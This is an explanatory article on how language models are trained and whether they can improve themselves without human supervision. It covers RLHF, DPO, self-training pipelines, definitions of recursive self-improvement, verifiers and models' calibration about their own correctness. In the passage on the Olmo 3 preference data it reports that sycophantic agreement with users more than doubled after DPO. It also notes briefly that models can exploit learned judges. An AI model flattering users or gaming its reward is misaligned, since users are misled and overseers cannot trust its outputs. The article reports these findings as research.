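# Self-improvement of language models without human supervision: methods and evidence

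## How language models are trained: pretraining, transfer and human feedback

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further. Self-improvement roughly means that a model gets better by training on its own answers or its own judgments of them. Without human supervision, nobody writes sample answers, compares answers or marks them during this process. Knowing what people do in ordinary training helps show what a model would then have to do for itself. People do a great deal, and the field's terms don't always make clear where.

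Developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection (pretraining). They rely on what the model learns carrying over to other tasks (transfer learning). They then adjust the model so that people like its answers better. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Pretraining

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has more than 100,000 entries. The model is a very long formula that takes a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every entry on the list. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion of them but uses only 49 billion to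 process any one token.

In training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next. The penalty is the next-token loss:

loss = −log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. It is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for 0.5 and zero for 1. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes all the changes at once and goes on to the next batch. DeepSeek did this over 33 trillion tokens.

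In machine learning, supervision means that someone has attached a right answer to each example. Researchers call pretraining unsupervised because the right answer at every position is the next token, which is already in the text. The word "unsupervised" misleads newcomers because people wrote that text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, refer to the "completely unsupervised nature" of this training and also point out that its data come from humans with a wide range of goals and skills.

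People also choose the training text. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA mixed 19 categories of text, favouring variety for the first 15 trillion tokens and quality for the last 5 trillion. Other models generated some of this text. In a trial on a related model, staff added machine-written questions that followed the form of those in the training portions of public test sets, and the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9.

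Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives an example of a base model that treats an instruction as a passage to complete.

### Transfer, from fine-tuning to prompting

A model trained to predict the next token can be adapted to other tasks through transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. *Low-Shot Classification* (2019) describes ULMFiT, the method introduced in Howard and Ruder's *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), as one of the first popular successes of transfer learning in language processing. Howard and Ruder trained a language model on general text from Wikipedia, then on text from the target task, so that it learned the language typical of, for example, restaurant reviews. Finally, they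 added two new layers and trained the whole model on labeled examples. The resulting model beat specially engineered systems on six text classification tasks. People still had to supply a new set of labels for the last stage of each task.

OpenAI's GPT-1 followed five months later. It was trained in much the same steps but used a transformer, a different kind of network on which most later models build. According to *GPT* (2018), a summary of the work, OpenAI pretrained the model on more than 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then adapted it to each task by fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

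GPT-3 made fine-tuning optional. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues trained a model with 175 billion parameters, compared with 17 billion for the largest earlier model they list. They put the task in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 worked examples, one-shot prompts contained one, and zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction in plain language. Few-shot scores rose fastest as models grew. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. That is about a hundredth of what DeepSeek used six years later.

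Between 2018 and 2020, the human contribution per task shrank from a labelled dataset to a few examples or a sentence. But prompting is of limited use for self-improvement because it does not change the model's parameters. The model loses whatever it gained from the examples once the prompt is removed.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from helping a user. To address this mismatch, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Their method has three steps.

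OpenAI began with demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to write good answers to prompts. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, but for the first models the contractors wrote the prompts too. The fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 prompts. Training used the next-token loss again, this time to predict the contractors' answers. Developers usually count the loss only on the answer's tokens and treat the prompt as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) explains.

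Good answers take time to write, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. In the second step, therefore, the contractors compared. For some 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number r for how good the answer is. Its loss on one pair is

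loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, and r_l is the score of the other. The function sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns any number into a probability. The formula relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first to the second.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.3 and answer B at 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) = 1/(1 + 0.33) = 0.75, so the predicted chance that the labeller chooses A is about 75%. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.29 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.39 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient three times as large. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the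 scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. When the team split the contractors into groups, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of people whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of people outside that group. This accuracy is respectable, but the reward score that guides all later training still contradicts the individual person's choice in more than a quarter of comparisons.

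The third step needed prompts, about 31,000 of them, but no human answers or rankings. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, since it is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimization or PPO, changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

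E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. In the second, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference, a frozen copy of the model from the demonstration step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For one prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and reference agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The developers choose β, which sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

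The penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. If training pushes the score too high, the policy produces poor text that scores well, which is called over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method:

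π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the old probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale.

An example with two possible answers to a prompt shows the trade-off between reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model. The reference model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1.1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies B's weight by e^1.1, about 3, and after rescaling B has a probability of 0.25. That probability rises to 0.5 with β = 0.5 and to more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. When β is 1, always giving B would raise the average reward to 1.1 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a total of −1.2. Giving B a quarter of the time yields an average reward of 0.275 and a penalty of 0.09, for a total of about 0.18, the highest any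 mixture can reach.

The solution rescales the probabilities that the reference assigns to each answer. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward, and an answer that the reference gives once in a billion attempts needs a very large reward, or a very small β, to show up at all. In practice nobody can compute the solution directly for a real model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so PPO approximates it by sampling.

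Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced it. Still, Ouyang and colleagues caution that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The model also did worse than before on several public language tests, and the team had to mix pretraining text into the last training step to recover most of the loss.

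InstructGPT combines pretraining, transfer and human feedback. Pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens gave the model its abilities, and transfer allowed only 13,000 prompts with demonstrations to redirect them. The fine-tuning data were more than 96% English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which the base model had already learned. The evidence for this is a set of examples, without a measured rate. Training on human comparisons then determined which of its possible answers the model would give most often.

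Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the comparison and reinforcement learning steps, training a new reward model for each new policy. But every round needs new comparisons from people.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to optimize the same objective. Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward in terms of the policy, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting that difference into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself, −log sigmoid(β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred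 answer and lowers that of the other, and the update is stronger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. It still needs someone to judge which answer in each pair is better.

### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

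That "someone" is now often another model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion chosen for mathematics, code and knowledge questions, then long documents. It then went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from checking the answer and not from a preference. Training the larger model took 56 days, about 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after it.

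*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 were produced without contractors. In one part of the data, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer and a model with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one, so model size replaced human judgment. In another part, of 125,000 pairs, a GPT model did the judging. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what the user seems to believe) more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed elevated through RLVR.

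DeepSeek has moved further from the InstructGPT pattern. It trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. When a program can check the answer, it supplies the reward. Otherwise, the model itself grades answers against written rubrics, replacing a reward model that only output a number. It is trained to grade as well as to answer, which DeepSeek says takes only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek then combines more than ten specialists into one final model by distillation, which means training one model to match the probabilities of another. The final model writes the answers, and training minimises the KL divergence between it and the specialists. RLHF uses the same quantity to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

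NVIDIA likewise took most of its example answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra from other models. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked through terminal tasks and, together with a variant, wrote the mathematics answers. An open model from OpenAI wrote the 3.5 million competition code examples. Small models go through similar stages. The pipeline in *Limite 1B* (2026) consists of distillation, a short round of DPO, and then reinforcement learning interleaved with fine-tuning.

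People still write the rubrics and build the tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on one set of software tasks from human experts raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers of that Chinese model put expert human answers back into its reinforcement learning because they had observed that training on model-written answers alone tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose that is recognisably a model's.

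### Who decides what to change

*Limite 1B* notes that a base model has never trained on anything it wrote. A model's own answers enter its training during reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and another program, or the same model in a separate role as grader, scores it. The optimiser, a program outside the model, then calculates how each parameter affected the probability of that answer and changes the parameter by an amount that depends on the score and on a step size set by engineers. It is therefore imprecise to say that the model learns from its mistakes. The model has no access to a record of its past answers, so it cannot find that it tends to fail at long tables and choose to practise on them.

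At NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, employees found the patterns in their models' failures and decided what to do about them. NVIDIA put its chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, staff tested the model on internal benchmarks, identified its weaknesses and gathered data to address them. The company also ran its distillation twice, starting some of the second round's specialists from the improved student. This somewhat resembles self-improvement, but engineers picked the fields and set up the graders. At the Allen Institute, the Olmo team ran each of the later training stages several times with different step sizes and other settings.

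### Counting right answers

Measuring whether a language model has improved depends on how its answers are generated. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every position, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time, apart from rounding effects in the hardware. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so ten attempts may give ten different answers. DeepSeek used sampling for its reasoning tests, at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

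Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, or ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, one draws n attempts at a problem, with n at least k, and counts the number c that are right. Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes the case of 50 right answers in 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula puts pass@10 at 0.948. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, comes to 0.944, which is in fact the value that the guide prints after rounding. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut is consistently too low. With few attempts the gap is serious: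 for one right answer in ten, the shortcut puts pass@10 at 0.65 and the formula at 1.

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores. If one model always solves the same 25 problems out of 100 and never the others, and another has a 25% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, both have a pass@1 of 25%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 25%, while the second scores about 94%. But most of the second model's answers are still wrong, so its higher score helps a user only if something can identify the correct ones.

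## What counts as self-improvement, and as doing without human supervision

Researchers disagree about how much outside help the term "self-improvement" allows. Training pipelines like those of DeepSeek and NVIDIA may or may not qualify, depending on where that limit is set.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement broadly. The process must be autonomous, meaning that nobody annotates data or corrects answers by hand once people have started it. It must also be continuous, with each round using what earlier rounds produced to make a stronger training signal for the next, so a single round of training does not qualify. The definition allows help from teacher models, reward models and outside verifiers. A small model could therefore count as improving itself if a much larger one corrected its attempts in each round, although most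 of what it gained would come from the larger model.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies something much narrower, a closed loop that starts with unlabelled questions and one model. That model has to produce every solution, judgment, reward and preference, which rules out reference answers, a second model and any program that runs code. Qi and colleagues chose this restriction to measure what a model's own signals can do, and they do not present it as the only legitimate kind of self-improvement. The restriction still allows earlier human work. Their experiments start from models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because the models must be able to judge answers on request.

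Each definition includes cases that the other excludes. A model that marks its own answers and trains on them for one round meets only Qi and colleagues' definition. A model that trains for many rounds on code that passes human-written tests meets only Yang and colleagues' definition. *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used the term in another way. Its organisers contrasted self-improvement with reinforcement learning, which they described as dependent on external rewards, but they accepted training data from other models.

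### Four kinds of change

Suppose a model gets a multiplication wrong in a draft, rereads the draft and corrects the figure. The correction improves the answer but not the model, which is as likely as before to make the same mistake in a later session.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They describe a system at time t as a pair (θ_t, Σ_t), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the program around the model (the harness or scaffold), which holds its standing instructions, memory, tools and control logic. The working notes for the current task form a separate state, X_t, which the system usually discards afterwards. Revising one answer changes only X. Ren and colleagues require self-improvement to last, so it must change θ or Σ.

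Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make the same distinction and add that saving the corrected document makes no difference. Yang and colleagues, however, include revision at answer time as one stage of their system, so a claim of self-improvement can mean only that a model improved an answer by revising it.

In the multiplication example, developers could change the weights by fine-tuning the model on corrected calculations. That is slow and expensive, but the gain may carry over to other tasks. Or the system could give itself a calculator or a standing instruction to check every multiplication. Changes to the surrounding program leave the weights unchanged, and they are usually quicker to make and easier to undo.

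Recursive self-improvement asks for more. Liu and colleagues use the word improver for whatever proposes, tests and applies the changes:

new version = improver(old version, feedback)

Self-improvement is recursive when the improver gets better along with the system, instead of staying the same as it ordinarily does, so later rounds use a better method of improvement. The idea is much older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once machines could design more capable successors. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change would raise its expected reward.

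A system that can edit its improver does not necessarily end up with a better one. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), Duan and colleagues call recursion structural if a revision carries over and controls a later round, and effective if it also produces better successors for a comparable budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a test for effective recursion in which an experimenter gives an early improver and a late one the same starting system and budget, then compares the successors they produce on fresh tasks. The paper examines 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and 23 of those reported some related comparison. Only 4 of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points at a matched budget. In the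 other 22, a later gain could have come from a stronger starting system or more computation.

### What people still supply

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes that every self-improvement result should come with two numbers, one for what the process amplified and one for what it imported. The imports are easy to miss. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules, as Ren and colleagues recount. People can supply a language model with at least the following:

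- pretraining text
- questions, which determine what the model practises even when they come without answers
- reference answers, as in STaR, a 2022 method that keeps the model's reasoning when it ends in the right answer
- comparisons between answers, as in RLHF
- written principles or rubrics for a judge to apply
- checking programs, such as unit tests, proof checkers or the rules of a game
- training settings, such as step sizes and the number of attempts per question
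- the decision when to stop.

Choosing training settings and a stopping point well usually requires correct answers, so these choices can be a less obvious form of supervision. Qi and colleagues had their model vote repeatedly on each of its own solutions and kept only verdicts above a threshold. After a third round of training, accuracy on logic puzzles ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on the threshold. Three of the four thresholds gave accuracy slightly below the previous round's 43.3%.

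The table shows what each family needs beyond that. Qi and colleagues describe INTUITOR as rewarding a model for its own confidence. Absolute Zero has a model write coding problems, which a program checks by running the code. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model judge answers against written principles. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

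| Family of methods | Questions | Reference answers | Human comparisons | Principles given to the model | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | No, but sample answers | Yes | No | No |
| Training on checked answers (STaR, RLVR) | Yes | Yes, or a program | No | No | Yes, or reference answers |
| AI judge with principles (Constitutional AI) | Yes | No | Sometimes, to train the judge | Yes | No |
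| Model marks its own answers | Yes | No | No | Only an instruction to judge | No |
| Agreement or confidence as reward (INTUITOR) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Training on unchecked answers of its own | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Self-written problems (Absolute Zero) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | No | Yes, the rules |

Every family also needs training settings and a stopping point, and all except AlphaZero start from pretraining text.

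Even when people supply nothing during training, they may still review the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them partly by who validates an improvement. In nearly all of them, a program or model produces the training signal, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment. The survey calls a system "closed loop" if no person reviews it, even if the verifier came from outside the system. This condition is much weaker than the one Qi and colleagues set.

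### Hard cases

In the last step of InstructGPT's training, human labelling has ended and the language model trains against a frozen reward model for as long as the engineers choose. This meets the autonomy requirement because no person takes part, and Yang and colleagues expressly allow reward models. It fails the continuity requirement because the reward model does not learn from the new answers, so its signal never gets stronger. It also fails the closed-loop test because every reward derives from human comparisons. The step is best described as delayed human supervision, so it does not count as self-improvement without human supervision. The stored judgments are also useful for only a limited time, because long training against them ends in over-optimisation.

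AlphaZero is a better candidate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights and gave it no human games. Its network reads a position and produces move probabilities p and a predicted result v. Before each training move, a search of 800 simulated continuations turns p into better move probabilities, q. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

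(z − v)² − Σ q log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network learns to predict results and to choose at once the moves that the search found with effort. A better network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets. After 4 hours and millions of games, the chess version had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion program, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it.

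AlphaZero counts as self-improvement under the broad definition, if that definition is extended beyond language models. No person judged its moves or games, and each round built on the one before. It fails the closed-loop test because the rules of the game, a perfect outside verifier, determine who won. Silver and colleagues report that they also supplied a network matched to the grid of the board, exploration noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on game length. The network improves and helps produce its own training targets, but the recursion is partial at most because the researchers fixed the learning algorithm and the number of training steps (700,000).

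AlphaZero is a poor guide to what language models can do, because no set of rules determines whether an essay or a diagnosis is right. Its skill also did not transfer between games; according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that a successor, MuZero, learned a model of the rules during self-play and used it to plan. MuZero still played its actual moves in the real game.

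A model that trains on all its own outputs, both right and wrong, should learn nothing if it samples from its unaltered probabilities. The average next-token loss is then a constant plus the KL divergence between the original model and the model in training. That divergence starts at zero, its minimum, so any change comes from chance in the sample, and this kind of training does not count as improvement.

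Altering how the answers are sampled gives a very different result. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, a study from Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model answer about 10,000 programming problems once each, with the temperature changed and improbable tokens cut off. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. Its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench v6, a coding test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Changing the original model's temperature without training got it no higher than 43.5%. The method meets the closed-loop test because nothing in training depended on whether an answer was correct. Yang and colleagues' definition would exclude it because it consists of a single round. People chose the sampling settings, and in a separate experiment the team compared settings on the same benchmark.

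A model that only follows a constitution when it answers is not improving, since neither its weights nor the program around it change. If it judges its own answers against the constitution and trains on those judgments over several rounds, the process counts as self-improvement under the broad definition. It is harder to say whether the process does without human supervision. No person marks an answer, but people have decided what makes one answer better than another, and a few pages of their principles can determine the results of thousands of comparisons. On a plain reading, the closed loop excludes this input. The boundary is not so sharp, though, because Qi and colleagues also had to write instructions telling their model how to judge. When a model is told to look for logical errors, the puzzle still determines what is correct, whereas a constitution sets the standard itself. It therefore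 seems right to treat a constitution as a compact form of human supervision.

### Does improvement follow the strength of the verifier?

Chen, Wang and Qu rank sources of judgment by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because a sound one never accepts a false proof. Programs that run code against tests come second, because tests can miss errors. Learned judges, including reward models, come third, because their competence is limited and a model can learn to exploit them during training. A model's confidence in its own answers, or the agreement among them, comes last. The survey's central observation is that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the source of judgment is more reliable.

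The survey is right to call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The classification rested largely on search categories and on keyword rules for titles and abstracts, with one person making the corrections. There is also a selection effect. The survey suggests that research gathers around code and mathematics partly because verifiers that are easy to run make experiments there fast and publishable. It would be harder to show that a method improved essays.

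Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the verifier. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems. They kept the problems and the number of solutions fixed and changed the share of solutions that passed every test. Accuracy on 470 other problems rose by 7.39 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, 3.59 points when half were, and 1.89 points when a quarter were, so the gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct solutions.

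The same study shows that verifier "strength" is too vague. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions from the training set barely lowered performance as long as enough remained to fill it, while letting in a quarter of false passes lowered performance by 1.58 points. For this kind of training, a verifier should above all avoid accepting wrong answers. Rejecting correct answers mattered more with reinforcement learning, because it pushed the model away from solutions that worked.

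*MetaRSI / RSI2* goes further and states as a law that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement is possible. The Apple result fits poorly with that view, since the model gained 12.9 points without a verifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to abilities the model already had but that ordinary sampling failed to bring out. If so, a verifier may matter less for the first gain than for continued gains over many rounds. Even a good verifier does not guarantee continued gains, though. In one study of code training that Chen, Wang and Qu describe, the reward came from a genuine check of the code, yet accuracy climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

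## Whether a model can detect and correct its own errors

Without an outside verifier, a model in training has only its own judgment to rely on, and how good that judgment is depends on the task. For example, a model that multiplies four-digit numbers might correctly estimate that its latest product has a 60% chance of being right, which is enough to filter answers for training. To correct a wrong answer, it has to find the error, such as the line where it dropped a carry. It might also work out from hundreds of attempts that it drops carries mostly when a number contains a zero, and that it should practise such numbers. There is the least evidence for this third ability, detecting a pattern in its own performance.

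### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group the answers by confidence and average the differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy.

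Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence, and seven are right. It gives the other ten with 60% confidence, and five are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so its calibration error, the average of the two gaps, is 15 points.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't be used to filter out wrong answers. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC matters more than calibration for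 self-training, because a filter helps only if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of the early language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got better results with Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters. When a question came with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

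Kadavath and colleagues had the models answer open questions and then judge whether their answers were true. Answers that the largest model gave more than a 50% chance of being true were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on completing stories.

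RLHF damaged the models' calibration by making them put too much probability on their top answers. A sampling temperature of 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected this on three tests. OpenAI described the same pattern in its 2023 GPT-4 report, where calibration was good after pretraining and worse after later training. Methods that use [confidence as a training reward](#) may therefore rely on a signal that earlier training has already distorted.

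### Predicting success on longer tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied tasks that take more steps than answering a trivia question. They tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to about four files on average. One copy of the model attempted the task, and a second copy estimated the chance of success, either from the task description and the existing code or after reading the finished patch. The second copy could read files but not run tests.

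| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and after the attempt none could tell good patches from bad ones much better than random guessing. Their estimates from before the attempt were slightly better at this, although they were based on less information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident.

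Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line addition an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), which improves calibration but doesn't help tell them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but again the difference could be due to chance.

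Newer models solve far more tasks of this kind. A higher success rate reduces overconfidence even if the model gets no better at assessing itself. For example, a model that always predicts a 75% chance of success is no longer overconfident once it succeeds 75% of the time. A higher success rate alone does not improve AUROC in this way.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 programming tasks. They expected the estimates to improve as the models worked, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with reasoning training did no better than those without.

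### Whether a model has inside information about itself

A model could predict some of its failures by learning which questions are hard for language models, but any other model could do the same. Philosophers use the term privileged access for a person's ability to know their own mental states in a way an observer can't, such as knowing that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. If models have nothing like this, a model has no special advantage in judging its own work.

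In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to some prompt, such as the answer's second character, without letting it write the answer first. They fine-tuned this model on examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. If both models rely only on the examples, neither should be consistently better at predicting the first model's behaviour.

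Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. After further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour (35.4%) better than the old (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

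Binder and colleagues suspect that the model computes the beginning of its answer internally and reads the property from that. This would explain why the method failed for longer outputs, such as when the model had to predict the sentiment of a film review it would write. It would also limit what the result means for error detection, because internal access to its own answer doesn't give a model the same access to the facts that determine whether the answer is true.

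The evidence that a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can is much weaker. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pretraining data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's predicted chance of success was about 6 points higher on the questions it alone got right than on those only the other got right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama did. When the answers were hidden, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) makes the fair objection that models tend to fail on the same questions, so an observer that knows only its own weak spots can appear to know the other model's. Testing only on questions where the models differ avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues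 did this and found a real but small advantage.

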